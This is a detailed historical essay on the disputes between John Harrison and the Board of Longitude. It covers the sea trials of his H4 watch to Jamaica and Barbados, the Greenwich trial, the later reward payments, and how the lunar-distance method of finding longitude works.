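The longitude objection was correct, but the error was too small to matter much. Most of the evidence for the successful result comes from a 1763 pamphlet, almost certainly by James Short, a telescope maker who supported Harrison. Short took Port Royal's longitude from a transit of Mercury across the Sun observed from both London and Jamaica. Ocean Navigator found that a 1762 chart placed the port 60 seconds of time too far east, and that three navigation manuals were out by 32 to 52 seconds. For the trial, only the difference in longitude between Portsmouth and Port Royal mattered,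 and Short's figure for this was 9 seconds too small. Correcting it makes the watch 14.1 seconds slow, an error of about 3.4 miles. Even an error of a full minute, as on the chart, would have been only about half of what the trial permitted. The objection also came late, since the organisers had accepted the old longitude before the ship sailed.

The rate is a much bigger problem, because the watch would have missed the limit for the full reward without the allowance of 216 seconds. An error of one second in the nine-day comparison at Portsmouth becomes nine seconds after 81 days. If the comparison was wrong by about 12 seconds in the unfavourable direction, the watch was outside the limit.

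Two of the Commissioners, both known for their astronomy, thought the comparison could be wrong because someone had moved the instrument between the morning and afternoon observations. Harrison replied that they did not understand one of the simplest instruments in astronomy. He was right that the move itself did little harm, since carrying the instrument a hundred yards east or west changes the local time by only about a third of a second. But the method requires the instrument to mark the same height both times, which it won't do if its tilt changes. For a November Sun at Portsmouth, observed two and a half hours from noon, a change in tilt of one minute of arc shifts the calculated noon by about five seconds. If the tilt changed on only one of the two days, two and a half minutes of arc would be enough to put the watch outside the limit. Harrison doesn't mention whether anyone checked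 the level after moving the instrument, which would have answered the objection.

Ocean Navigator adds that neither Harrison declared a rate to the officials overseeing the trial. It quotes Jonathan Betts, curator of horology at the National Maritime Museum, who calls the trial "next to useless" for want of a rate. That is perhaps too harsh, because the observations behind the rate were made at Portsmouth before the voyage, so the rate was not simply fitted to the result. Without a declaration, though, Harrison's side could still choose which observations to use after learning the result. Nine days of observations in an English autumn were also a poor guide to how the watch would run in the tropics. Even so, with no allowance for rate, the watch was only 53 to 55 miles out, depending on the longitude used for Port Royal, which is within the 60-mile limit for the lowest reward tier.

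The Commissioners also worried about luck. Gould reports one argument that a speculator could carry 144 ordinary watches across the Atlantic, find one that was right on landing, and have as good a claim as Harrison. The comparison was weak because Harrison had named his watch before it sailed. If each ordinary watch had one chance in fifty of arriving within the limit, at least one of 144 would succeed about 95% of the time, but a single watch named beforehand would succeed only 2% of the time. The Commissioners had better grounds for the more modest worry that H4 was a fairly good watch that had done unusually well on one voyage.

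The voyage home gives some support to both sides. William Harrison brought H4 back in the sloop Merlin through very rough weather, and had to keep it on the poop because nowhere else was dry. Gould puts the total error after five months at 1 minute 53.5 seconds, or about 18 miles at Portsmouth. This error was measured against Portsmouth time, which does not require knowing the longitude of Jamaica, so the objection about Port Royal does not apply. The result still relies on the disputed rate, assuming that Gould's figure includes the same allowance. If the watch was only five seconds out at Jamaica, almost all the error arose on the way home, so the five-second error was not typical of the watch's performance. But 18 miles was well within the tightest limit. The official trial had ended at Jamaica, and the Commissioners did not have to count the return.

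### The dispute over the computations

Harrison objected mainly to how the Commissioners had reached their decision. They had appointed three men to calculate from the observations whether the watch had kept its longitude. With £20,000 at stake, Harrison asked to name someone to check the calculations, but the Commissioners refused. After ruling against him, they also refused his request for a copy of the calculations.

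Harrison says he did not see the calculations until three years later, when the House of Commons had called for them. His dating fits with a Navy account of longitude spending that, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, the Commons ordered on 23 January 1765. Harrison says two of the three computations were "absolutely inconclusive, proving nothing", and the third was in his favour.

If that is true, it supports the Commissioners more than Harrison allows. Two of the three appointed calculators, all working from the same observations, had reached no conclusion, which is a reasonable basis for calling the experiments insufficient. However, Harrison also says the Commissioners declared that the watch had *not* kept its longitude within the limits, which none of the three computations, as he describes them, would support. The minute records only that the evidence fell short. The Board's minutes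 are not fully reliable, so it is hard to tell whether Harrison exaggerated the ruling or someone softened it in the record.

The Commissioners seem to have had no good reason to withhold the computations. Harrison already had the observations, so there was no secret to protect. He could have used the computations to see whether the calculators had disagreed about Jamaica's longitude, the watch's rate or the arithmetic, each of which would have called for a different remedy. His request for a checker was also reasonable, because a checker could point out a mistake but could not change the ruling.

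### A redesigned trial at Barbados

Harrison agreed to a second voyage in late 1762, but asked for four or five months to alter the watch. H4's balance, the wheel whose swings regulate the watch, took slightly less time to make a long swing than a short one. Harrison added a small pin against the balance spring to even this out, so the watch that went on the second voyage was not quite the same as the one that had gone to Jamaica.

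In February 1763 Parliament passed an Act under which Harrison could receive £5,000 as soon as he disclosed the principles of the watch, and the rest after one or more further trials. The arrangement failed, and Gould blames the Earl of Morton, who chaired the men named to receive the disclosure, for demands that Harrison could not meet.

The instructions for the second voyage, dated 9 August 1763, dealt with the main technical faults of the Jamaica trial. Observers would determine the destination port's longitude again by timing eclipses of Jupiter's moons there and at Portsmouth, and would use equal altitudes to check the watch. The Commissioners had wanted H4 rated at Greenwich before it sailed. Harrison agreed at first but later refused to part with the watch until he had gained something from it. The two sides settled on having the Harrisons give the rate to the Secretary of the Admiralty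 in a sealed paper before the ship left.

Harrison also asked the Commissioners to add to the instructions that, if the experiment succeeded, he should receive his reward "*without further Trouble*". According to Harrison, Lord Sandwich, who was then presiding, told his son William that this would be "mere Tautology", because giving the instructions already implied it. Harrison's account, published in a 1767 pamphlet arguing his own case, relies on William's report of the meeting. If Sandwich did say it, he gave Harrison good reason to think that another success would settle the matter. But Harrison had asked for a written commitment and failed to get one. The Act of 1763, at least as Gould summarises it, also allowed more than one further trial.

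The Commissioners sent two men ahead to make the observations: Nevil Maskelyne, who later became Astronomer Royal, and Charles Green, assistant to the Astronomer Royal of the day. The Commissioners chose Barbados instead of Jamaica because Maskelyne's health was poor and Jamaica was notorious for fever. According to Royal Museums Greenwich (2013), Maskelyne and Green's ship, the Princess Louisa, sailed on 23 September 1763. John Bradley, nephew of the late Astronomer Royal, made the matching observations at Portsmouth.

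Before boarding HMS Tartar with H4 in February 1764, William Harrison sent in a declaration of the watch's rate. He expected it to gain 3 seconds a day at 42° Fahrenheit, 2 at 52°, 1 at 62° and none at 72°, and to lose 1 second a day at 82°. He explained that he and his father had remade the device that compensates for heat and cold but had run out of time to adjust it fully. He said he would "abide by" an average gain of one second a day for the whole voyage, which gave the Commissioners a single figure that nobody could change afterwards. He also promised daily thermometer readings so that a more exact correction could be calculated later.

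The Tartar left Portsmouth on 28 March, after William had checked the watch's rate against a pendulum clock in a temporary observatory, and reached Barbados on 13 May. There he learned that Maskelyne had been praising his own method of finding longitude from the Moon. William objected that a competitor should not be observing, and the Tartar's captain supported him. Baker, introducing Maskelyne's observation book in the *Papers of Nevil Maskelyne*, points out that the Harrisons had known well beforehand that Maskelyne would take part and that he was interested in the lunar method. Everyone eventually agreed that Maskelyne and Green would observe on alternate days, with the captain and three other witnesses present. The objection came late, but the compromise was sensible because a second observer and witnesses made it harder for anyone to bias the results. It also let the trial go ahead without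 replacing Maskelyne, which would have been difficult on a distant island.

Gould gives the time difference between Portsmouth and Barbados as 3 hours 54 minutes 18.2 seconds by observation and 3 hours 54 minutes 56.6 seconds by the watch. The watch was out by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks. Gould does not say outright whether this figure includes the allowance of one second a day. If it doesn't, subtracting about 49 seconds leaves an error of about 10 seconds in the other direction. The table uses 38.4 seconds.

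| | Jamaica, 1761–62 | Barbados, 1764 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | HMS Deptford | HMS Tartar |
| Longitude of the port | Earlier determination | New observations of Jupiter's moons |
| Rate allowed | Losing 2⅔ s a day | Gaining 1 s a day |
| Declared before sailing? | No | Yes, in writing |
| Error in time | 5.1 s | 38.4 s |
| Error in longitude | 1.3′ | 9.6′ |
| Error in nautical miles at the port | 1.2 | 9.4 |
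| Time error equal to 30 miles at the port | 126 s | 123 s |

The Jamaica error looks much better, but the Barbados result is stronger evidence, because the allowance was small and fixed in advance.

The new reference answer had its own margin of error. *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966), another chapter of the biography, reports that nine observations of Jupiter's innermost known moon at Barbados and five at Portsmouth gave the island's longitude to within 8.77 miles. That was exceptionally accurate for the time, but the margin was nearly as large as the error the trial found in the watch. The chapter also gives the time difference between the two places as 3 hours 54 minutes 2 seconds, which would put the watch out by about 55 seconds, or 13 miles. Even with the full 8.77 miles added to that error, the total is only about 22 miles, so H4 still passed.

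William took the watch home in a merchant ship, without official precautions against interference. Gould says that on its return to Portsmouth it had gained 54 seconds in 156 days beyond the declared gain of one second a day, and that using the temperature figures instead turns this into a loss of 15 seconds. Those statements are hard to reconcile, because together they imply an average temperature of about 58°F on a journey that included three weeks at Barbados, where the average was 86° or 87°. If 54 seconds was the gain before any allowance, the implied average is a more plausible 68°F. The watch would then have been 102 seconds slow by the declared rate, which is still within half a degree of longitude but much less impressive.

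### The finding of February 1765

On 9 February 1765 the Commissioners resolved unanimously that H4 had kept the longitude on the voyage to Barbados within the strictest limit of the 1714 Act, and "even considerably within the same". But they declined to pay the full reward because Harrison had not explained how the watch worked. They proposed to pay half once he explained it and the other half once more timekeepers had performed equally well. Parliament soon put these terms into a new Act.

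Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* gives the main reason as the need to be sure that H4 was not a one-off. This differed from the concern in 1762 that the watch had succeeded by luck. A second successful voyage made luck a much less likely explanation, but repeated trials of one watch gave little evidence of how well another would perform. Parliament had wanted a method for ships in general, and so far only Harrison, who was 71, was known to be able to make such a watch.

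The Commissioners could not judge from H4's design whether other workmen could copy the watch. Harrison had shown it to them assembled, but an elaborate cover hid the part that compensated for temperature, and even removing the hands was slow work. No one had tested the watch in ordinary use either. It lay on a cushion, and on both voyages William Harrison looked after it, adjusting its position to suit the lie of the ship. A navigator without his training might have got worse results.

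Some evidence did suggest that another skilled maker could carry out at least part of Harrison's design. In 1753 the watchmaker John Jefferys made a pocket watch that included some of Harrison's improvements. Gould says it went almost as well as H4 and that Admiral Campbell used it successfully on two voyages. This does not show that another maker could reproduce H4. The Commissioners may not have known about the voyages, or may have made their decision before Campbell sailed.

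Harrison's best argument was about timing. He says he first heard after the Barbados trial that the Commissioners could order other trials and add conditions. If they had always had that power, he asked, why had Parliament specified any trial at all? The Commissioners were already worrying about chance in 1762, and they spent much of the following year redesigning the trial. Their changes gave a better measurement of H4 but did not show whether other watches could match it. The 1762 resolution had called for Harrison's clock to go on the second voyage too, but Gould's account of the trial mentions only H4. Asking for a second watch before the Tartar sailed would have delayed the trial, perhaps by years, but Harrison would have known what he still had to prove.

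*The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute as being over adequate testing, how trials were judged, disclosure and whether others could reproduce the invention. After February 1765, the Commissioners no longer disputed that H4 had passed its trial, but they had not made clear what would count as reproducing it. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* summarises an undated draft of the terms, under which Harrison would receive £7,500 for disclosing the principles and handing over his timekeepers. With the £2,500 he had received earlier, this made up the first half of the reward. A further £10,000 would follow once other timekeepers had been made and found accurate to within 30 miles. The summary does not specify who had to make them. Gould thought Harrison had to make them himself, while Royal Museums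 Greenwich takes the condition to mean that other makers had to. More watches from Harrison's workshop would show that he could repeat his success, but not that the supply could continue without him.

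## New conditions after the result: the 1765 Act, the Greenwich trial and the payment of 1773

The Commissioners' terms became law on 10 May 1765. Harrison would get half of the £20,000, less the £2,500 he had already received, once he had explained his watch, H4, on oath and handed it over with his three earlier clocks for public use. He would get the other half once he had made more watches and the Commissioners were satisfied with them. According to Harrison, the Act didn't specify how many watches he had to make or what kind of trial they had to pass. He wrote in 1767 that from then on he considered the second half of the reward "as lost for ever".

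Under the 1714 Act, a successful voyage to the West Indies earned half the reward, but under Parliament's new terms Harrison would receive nothing for the voyage alone.

### The disclosure of August 1765

According to Cambridge Digital Library, the new Act allowed the Commissioners to require oaths from people with longitude schemes. Harrison objected that the oath they wrote for him contained words of "indeterminate and unlimited Meaning", and that they would not let him or his son William ask what the words meant. Such an oath would have left him open to a charge of holding something back, however much he explained. He eventually took it because he thought he would otherwise get nothing.

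The Board appointed six people to hear Harrison's explanation: the watchmakers Thomas Mudge, William Matthews and Larcum Kendall, the scientific instrument maker John Bird, and the Cambridge astronomers John Michell and William Ludlam. Maskelyne also attended, insisting that he had a right to as a Commissioner. Harrison took H4 apart in front of them, answered their questions and let them compare the parts with his drawings. On 22 August all seven signed a certificate that he had explained everything "to our entire Satisfaction" and that the drawings matched the parts.

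Maskelyne's notes from these sessions survive, with his queries and Harrison's answers. In one query, he asked what Harrison had changed in the watch after the voyage to Jamaica. Maskelyne turned the notes into an introduction for *The Principles of Mr Harrison's Time-Keeper*, which the Board published in 1767 with Harrison's drawings. The published version left out some details of the size and materials of the parts, which a workman copying the watch would have needed unless he could recover them from the plates.

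Harrison says the Commissioners promised that everyone who heard his explanation would be "upon Honour" to keep it secret, so that he could still claim rewards from foreign governments. Within a month Ludlam had published an account in the newspapers, and Harrison was sure the Board had allowed it. Harrison's word is the only evidence for the promise, which would have been odd, since the Commissioners wanted other people to be able to make the watch. Harrison seems to have thought the first £10,000 paid for an explanation to a few experts, while the Board acted as if it had bought the right to publish it.

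In late October 1765 Harrison received the certificate for the rest of the first half, and the Board told him to deliver the watch.

### The trial at Greenwich, 1766–67

H4 lay locked up at the Admiralty for six months. In April 1766 the Board decided to test it at the Royal Observatory, and on 5 May Maskelyne collected it in a box with three seals. The trial lasted until 4 March 1767. On most days Maskelyne or an assistant wound the watch and compared it with the observatory's transit clock, which they checked by observing the Sun as it crossed the meridian.

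When William delivered the watch in October, someone at the Board asked him whether it was as fit as before to find the longitude, and he said it was. Nobody asked the Harrisons for its current rate. This was strange, since William's written declaration of the rate had been one of the best features of the Barbados trial. The old figure of one second a day no longer applied, because John Harrison had altered the rate in an experiment after the disclosure. He says the family told friends, Members of Parliament and some Commissioners that H4 was now gaining 18 or 19 seconds a day.

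A gain of that size was not a fault in itself. Stanley, a modern reader of the *Principles*, points out that H4, unlike common watches, had no control for making it run faster or slower.

#### Several readings of the same six weeks

Harrison considered 6 July to 17 August 1766 the first six weeks in which the watch had been undisturbed. It gained 11 minutes 50 seconds, or 710 seconds, over those 42 days. The resulting error in longitude depends almost entirely on the daily gain a navigator would have assumed. If he had expected *r* seconds a day, his longitude at the end would have been wrong by |710 − 42*r*| / 240 degrees.

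| Expected gain per day | Where the figure comes from | Error in time | Error in longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | No correction | 710 s | 2.96° |
| 1 s | Declaration for the Barbados voyage | 668 s | 2.78° |
| 16.9 s | The same six weeks | 0 s | 0° |
| 18 s | Harrison's lower recollection | 46 s | 0.19° |
| 19 s | Harrison's higher recollection | 88 s | 0.37° |
| 20 s | Maskelyne's "near 20 seconds per day" | 130 s | 0.54° |

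The limit was half a degree, so H4 passes for any expected gain between about 14 and 19.8 seconds a day.

According to Harrison, Maskelyne judged the watch's first six weeks by comparing it directly with true time, as in the first row. Harrison was right to object, because Maskelyne himself reported that the watch had been gaining nearly 20 seconds a day "from the very first", and a navigator who knew that would have corrected for it.

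Harrison's own figure of 16.9 seconds has the opposite problem, since it comes from the same six weeks it corrects and so guarantees an error of zero. But he also claimed that with this rate H4 had stayed within the limit in every six-week period, except when it was very cold or when Maskelyne had placed it in positions it would never have at sea. That is a real test for the later periods, because he fixed the rate from earlier data. To pass, the watch had to gain between 9 minutes 50 seconds and 13 minutes 50 seconds in each of them. Harrison did not print his calculations, but wrote that if he was lying he would "hardly escape Contradiction". This was reasonable, since Maskelyne had published the readings and anyone could check the claim against them.

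He also offered to use 16.8 seconds a day, the average over nearly the whole trial. This is less fair, because any six weeks he checked would account for 42 of the 235 days in that average, so the watch's departure from its usual rate would look nearly a fifth smaller than it was.

The best test of the watch in July and August would use a rate fixed before July. The watch passes comfortably at Harrison's rate of 18 or 19 seconds a day, but he published those figures only in 1767, after seeing Maskelyne's tables. If Maskelyne's "near 20" describes May and June, the watch passes at 19.5 seconds but narrowly fails at exactly 20. The result for these six weeks therefore depends on a fraction of a second a day in a rate that neither man stated precisely at the time. A written declaration of the rate in October 1765 would have settled the result.

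#### Maskelyne's conclusion

The Commissioners ordered the results published in Maskelyne's *An account of the going of Mr. John Harrison's watch* (1767). Maskelyne concluded that H4 "cannot be depended upon to keep the Longitude within a Degree" on a six-week voyage to the West Indies, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight. Even for a fortnight, the watch had to be kept in a place that stayed some degrees above freezing, and in a frost he would trust it for only a few days. He still called it a useful and valuable invention, especially when combined with lunar distances.

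Maskelyne can't have based these conclusions only on the mistake that Harrison complained about. An uncorrected watch that gains 16.9 seconds a day is half a degree out after about a week, and Maskelyne allowed a fortnight. He presumably got his figures from the other comparison Harrison describes, which set each period against the one before it. Harrison ridiculed this too, but it is close to what a navigator has to do, which is to find the watch's rate over some weeks on land and then rely on that rate at sea.

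Maskelyne's method is stricter than Harrison's. If every six-week period is within two minutes of a fixed rate, one period can be two minutes fast and the next two minutes slow. A navigator who relied on the rate from the first would then be four minutes out by the end of the second, which is one degree of longitude. So if Harrison's claim was true, H4 would never have been more than a degree out by Maskelyne's method in ordinary conditions. Both men can be right only if Maskelyne's worst comparisons involved the frost or the unusual positions.

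Leaving out the unusual positions seems fair. Maskelyne had tried the watch upright to see whether its balance took the same time over long and short swings, and he agreed that it would never stand like that at sea. It is harder to judge whether the frost should be left out too. Harrison said he had never tested H4 as low as freezing point and had told Maskelyne so. William's declaration of 1764 supports Harrison, since it covered only 42° to 82° Fahrenheit. But Harrison also said that no ship had ever been that cold between decks in any climate yet explored, which is hard to believe of northern waters in winter. Frost would hardly have mattered on a voyage to the West Indies, but it did matter if the Commissioners were buying a method for the whole Navy.

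Maskelyne and Harrison also argued about heat. Maskelyne noticed that the watch's rate began to change on a few hot days in early August, although the indoor thermometer never rose above 73°. Harrison replied that the thermometer was in a shady part of the room, while the watch lay on a south-east-facing window seat in a box with a glass lid and a pane in the side. Sunlight could have made the box far hotter than the room. If Harrison's description is accurate, the thermometer was little use for judging how heat affected the watch.

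The August change is also a problem for Harrison, because it falls within the six weeks he chose for his rate. If H4 gained 20 seconds a day until 1 August, it must have averaged only about 12 seconds a day after that to gain 710 seconds in total. His steady rate of 16.9 seconds a day could be an average of two quite different rates.

Royal Museums Greenwich says that H4 did not perform well in this trial. H4 probably ran less evenly than on the way to Barbados, but it is much less certain whether the watch would have missed the limit on an ordinary voyage.

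#### Who watched the watch

Harrison had several other complaints about custody. Officers of Greenwich Hospital, a home for naval pensioners, held the second key, and he says some were so infirm that they could hardly climb the hill to the observatory. By his account, they unlocked the box, sat down until Maskelyne had finished, then locked it again. He also says that a bent nail could open the locks and that the officers' lock was out of order on 10 July.

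Maskelyne's papers on the trial partly answer this. They include a certificate for each day, signed by Maskelyne or an assistant and by someone from the Hospital. Harrison complained that the published book included none of these attestations. According to the guide to the papers, the book does reproduce the wording, so he may have meant that it lacked the individual signed certificates. In any case, a pensioner's signature shows that he was in the room, but it is weak evidence that he understood the comparison of the watch with the clock, and it does not show that the clock was right.

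If Maskelyne had altered the transit clock to make H4 look bad, he would also have had to falsify his observations of the Sun to hide the change. Harrison accused him of doing so. He thought the observations could not be genuine because Maskelyne gave them to a hundredth of a second, about twenty times finer than anyone else could manage. This is a poor argument, because averaging several genuine timings can give hundredths of a second. Harrison does not mention another possible check. Maskelyne compared Harrison's three earlier clocks with the same transit clock, so a sudden change in it would have appeared in every comparison under way at the time.

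Betts, in *John Harrison (1693–1776) and Lt. Cdr Rupert T. Gould R.N. (1890–1948)*, describes how Maskelyne arrived at Harrison's house without warning on 23 May 1766 to collect the three clocks, with a cart that had no springs. Harrison says one clock broke before it left the house and the journey damaged the other two. Betts calls their trial completely pointless, because the clocks were not the instruments that had earned the reward and were in no state to run well.

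Maskelyne's inference about repairs was more relevant to the Commissioners' purpose. H4 had kept close to true time on the way to Barbados but was now gaining nearly 20 seconds a day, so Maskelyne suspected that nobody could take it apart and reassemble it without changing its rate. Harrison answered that he had changed the rate deliberately, and that putting one screw back in the same place was enough to restore it after reassembly. Even if Maskelyne was right, the owner of a cleaned watch could find its new rate before sailing.

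Harrison was angered most by a remark about his motives. Maskelyne wrote that the watch's limitations might explain why Harrison, "as a Man of Prudence", had wanted it tried on voyages to the West Indies. Harrison took this as an accusation that he had arranged a test he knew the watch would pass, and replied that Parliament had chosen the test in 1714. The remark had no place in a report of measurements, and it appeared under the Commissioners' authority while they had yet to decide on £10,000 of his reward.

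### The second half of the reward

Harrison says he needed seven months to get the Commissioners to decide how many further watches they wanted. The number was two, according to the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude*. On 11 April 1767, another eleven months later, they proposed a trial, after the House of Commons had begun an enquiry. The watches would spend ten months with Maskelyne at Greenwich and then two months aboard a ship in the Downs, an anchorage off the coast of Kent.

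Harrison rejected this ten-month trial. He mentions no rule for scoring it, though the difficulty would have depended heavily on the rule. If the watches had to stay within two minutes over the whole period, with a rate declared at the start, the allowed error would average about 0.4 seconds a day, roughly a seventh of that allowed on a six-week voyage. If each six weeks counted separately, with a fresh rate each time, the trial might have been quite lenient. He also had no assurance that the Commissioners would pay if the watches passed. And he thought the trial would show only that a man who had made one such watch could make another, which would add no evidence about whether the method was practicable for others.

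Meanwhile, Harrison was trying to make copies of H4 without having the original. He asked the Board several times to lend it to him, offering security, so that workmen could copy its parts and he could find out whether some of the expensive ones were unnecessary. The Board refused, and later explained that Kendall needed the watch.

#### Kendall's copy

The Board had hired Kendall to copy H4 "part for part". According to Royal Museums Greenwich, he had little faith in the design and would not guarantee that the copy would perform well. Harrison complained that Kendall was being paid in advance for a watch that did not have to work at all. Their terms did differ, but the two men were doing different jobs. The Board was paying Kendall a fixed price for his labour, which was a sensible way to find out whether H4 could be copied.

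Kendall showed the copy, now called K1, to the Board in May 1769, took it back for adjustment and delivered it again in January 1770. Five of the experts who had attended the disclosure examined it. *Prior to Cook's second voyage* quotes the minutes of 3 March, which record that the copy "agrees in all essential circumstances" with Harrison's. William Harrison inspected it too and admitted that it was even better made than his father's. Kendall received the agreed £450, and £50 more for nine months of adjusting the copy and for taking both watches to pieces.

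By early 1770 another workman had made a copy of the watch, but nobody knew whether it kept time at sea. James Cook took K1 on his second Pacific voyage from 1772 to 1775 and came to call it his "never failing guide". K1's performance was much better evidence that the design could be replicated than a second watch from Harrison's workshop, though Kendall was an exceptional craftsman who had attended the disclosure and had H4 in front of him. The evidence came too late to affect Harrison's reward, which Parliament settled while Cook was still at sea.

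#### The King and Parliament

Harrison and William finished one more watch, H5, in 1770. Harrison was 77, and at that pace he was unlikely to finish a second. He felt "extremely ill used" by the Commissioners and appealed to George III, who took a strong interest in watchmaking. The King tested H5 in 1772 at his private observatory in Richmond. Betts describes the results as extremely good and says the King then promised the Harrisons his support.

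This trial had no standing under the 1765 Act. It tested one watch, although the Commissioners wanted two, and it took place on land in an observatory they did not control. Its value to Harrison was political. After a debate in 1773, Parliament granted him £8,750 as "a further reward and encouragement" for inventing the timekeeper and disclosing its principles. The Yorkshire Almanac's *Parliament belatedly awards John Harrison part of the prize due to him* reproduces this wording from the *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle of public affairs. Parliament did not say that Harrison had met the terms of 1714 or of 1765, or that the Commissioners had treated him wrongly.

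Betts puts the total that Harrison received, including expenses, at £23,065. The line above the total in this table is that sum minus the two large payments.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| First half of the reward, including the £2,500 granted in 1762 | £10,000 |
| Parliament's grant of 1773 | £8,750 |
| Progress payments and expenses | £4,315 |
| Total | £23,065 |

Harrison still complained that he had been underpaid, and the first two payments in the table support him, since they total £18,750, which is £1,250 less than the top reward. All the payments together come to £3,065 more than the Act had promised. The dispute is whether the progress payments were advances on the reward or wages for decades of development. The £2,500 granted in 1762 is the only one that the Commissioners are known to have said, when they made it, would be deducted from the reward.

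In 1774 Parliament replaced the earlier longitude Acts with a new one. According to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks, the new Act halved the rewards and set out in great detail the trials a timekeeper had to pass.

### A broken promise or a fair demand?

Harrison thought the Commissioners had broken a promise. Parliament had named a voyage and an error limit in 1714, and he had spent nearly forty years working towards them. He accepted that the Commissioners could use their judgment when choosing promising proposals and paying small sums for experiments. But to him the voyage was "the last grand Test", and he believed that passing it gave him as good a right to £20,000 as any landowner had to his estate.

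The case for the Commissioners starts from the words "practicable and useful" in the 1714 Act. Oikofuge's *Two books about longitude*, which draws on histories by Derek Howse and by Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt, suggests that Harrison naively imagined a competition to build one timekeeper that could pass one test, when the government needed something hundreds of ships could use. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, sees the central problem of the longitude programme as how to explain an esoteric scheme to other people so that they could use it.

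Oikofuge also doubts that the Board was biased against Harrison, since it had given him £3,250 over 24 years. That was enough to place him among the best-paid few per cent in England, before deducting the cost of his tools and materials. There is no evidence that Maskelyne ever applied for a reward, although Harrison accused him of a financial interest in the lunar method. Harrison believed that most Commissioners were innocent, and that busy office-holders had deferred to the few members who knew the science.

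Harrison also addressed practicability, which he divided into three questions: whether a timekeeper could find the longitude at all, whether other workmen had enough information to make one, and whether the price would be too high. The Commissioners could hardly deny the first after encouraging him for decades. On the second, he pointed to the published drawings and to Mudge, who had told the House of Commons that he could make the watches as well as Harrison. On the third, he expected the price to fall to about £100 within a few years, once workmen specialised in different parts, and perhaps to £70 or £80 with a simpler mechanism.

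The first answer is strong, but the other two are promises. Mudge had not yet made a copy, and K1 eventually cost £500. Betts compares the price of fifty such watches with that of a large warship. K1's price doesn't refute Harrison's estimate, which assumed a division of labour that did not yet exist, but the Commissioners had good reason to want more than his opinion.

The Board was right to want disclosure and replication, and the public benefited from both. Betts thinks that John Arnold, who later helped turn the marine timekeeper into a practical product, took many of his ideas from the published description of H4. But the Board made Harrison's reward depend on these things after he had passed the test. Disclosure was the easier condition to defend, because Parliament had already offered him £5,000 for it in 1763 and he could satisfy it in a few days. The demand for more watches was much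 worse. At first the Board fixed neither the number of watches nor a trial for them, and the work took years from a man in his seventies. Paying Kendall gave the Board better evidence that others could make the watch, and it could have paid him without withholding Harrison's money.

Harrison said he would have been content with "a judicial Determination" of whether the 1714 Act entitled him to the reward. What a court would have decided is hard to guess. His claim to the half that depended on the voyage looks stronger, because the Commissioners had certified the result themselves, while the half for protecting ships near the shore still depended on their opinion. A judge might also have read "practicable" as the Commissioners did. The 1765 Act kept the question from reaching a court, since any judge would now have had to apply the new terms. Harrison says Parliament passed it at the Commissioners'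 request, and Baker and colleagues likewise describe the Board as hardening its position through legislation. The Commissioners, although a party to the dispute, were again the judges of whether Harrison had met the terms.

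## The Board's other claimants: lunar tables, Mudge, Arnold and Earnshaw

The 1765 Act that set new conditions for Harrison also rewarded work on the rival method of finding longitude, which uses the Moon. Parliament granted £3,000 to the widow of the German astronomer Tobias Mayer for his tables of the Moon's motion, and £300 to the mathematician Leonhard Euler for theorems Mayer had used to make them. Over the next forty years the Board also quarrelled with the watchmakers Thomas Mudge, John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw. These cases are useful because Harrison was an unusually difficult claimant, and a fault that recurs with other claimants probably lay in the Board's procedure.

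### Finding longitude from the Moon

A navigator with a good watch carries the time of a known port on board. The lunar-distance method gets that time from the sky. The Moon moves against the stars by roughly its own width every hour, so its angle from the Sun or a star changes steadily, and astronomers can predict it. The navigator then works through these steps:

1. Measure the angle between the edge of the Moon and the Sun or a bright star with a sextant, and measure the height of both above the horizon at about the same moment.
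2. Allow for the apparent width of the Moon, and of the Sun if it is the other body, to get the angle between their centres.
3. Correct for refraction, which is the bending of light in the air, and for parallax. Parallax arises because the navigator stands on the Earth's surface, while the tables give the angle as seen from its centre.
4. Look up the corrected angle in the tables, which list it for every three hours of Greenwich time, and find the exact time by proportion.
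5. Compare Greenwich time with local time, allowing one degree of longitude for every four minutes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tables put the Moon 45°0′ from the Sun at 3:00 p.m. at Greenwich and 46°30′ from it at 6:00. A corrected angle of 45°50′ is five ninths of the way between them, so the time at Greenwich is 4:40. If the local time is 2:00, the difference is 160 minutes and the ship is 40 degrees west of Greenwich.

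If the navigator had misread the angle by one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, the calculation would have given a Greenwich time of 4:42 and a longitude of 40½ degrees. The Moon moves away from the Sun by about 30.5 minutes of arc an hour, so one minute of arc corresponds to 118 seconds of time, or 0.49 degrees of longitude. With a star the figure is 0.46 degrees, because the Moon moves slightly faster against the stars. An error in the angle therefore becomes nearly thirty times as large in the longitude. Parallax can shift the Moon by almost a degree, so a navigator who forgot to correct for it could get the longitude wrong by more than 25 degrees.

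Parliament's tightest limit allowed a total error of only about one minute of arc from the tables, the sextant, the observer and the arithmetic. If the tables and the observer each typically contributed an independent error of that size, the combined error would be about 1.4 minutes of arc, or 42 miles at the equator, which would qualify only for the lowest reward tier.

The method has one large advantage over a watch because its error doesn't build up during the voyage. If a watch's rate differs by one second a day from what the navigator expects, the longitude is wrong by 0.18 degrees after six weeks and 0.76 degrees after six months. An error of one minute of arc in observing the Moon makes the longitude wrong by half a degree however long the voyage has lasted, so the Moon becomes the better guide after about four months. But the Moon is too close to the Sun to use for several days each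 month, and clouds can hide it for longer. A navigator with both methods could use the watch from day to day and check it against the Moon when possible.

### What the tables had to prove

According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, Mayer's tables went to London in 1755 to support his application for the longitude reward. Newton's theory had not described the Moon's motion accurately enough for navigation. Royal Museums Greenwich says Mayer blamed part of the problem on the observations behind the theory, and confirmed this by analysing historical observations and Bradley's recent ones.

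Bradley, then Astronomer Royal, had judged the tables good enough for one degree. Maskelyne tested them in 1761 on a voyage to the Atlantic island of St Helena. He reported an error of 1½ degrees on arrival, while dead reckoning, the usual estimate from speed and course, had been up to 10 degrees out. This was a great improvement for sailors, but 1½ degrees is about 87 miles at St Helena's latitude, too large an error for even the lowest reward tier. He did better on the way to Barbados in 1763, where MacTutor's *Nevil Maskelyne* gives errors of around 30 miles for the lunar method and 10 miles for Harrison's watch. A 30-mile error there corresponds to an error of only about one minute of arc in the angle.

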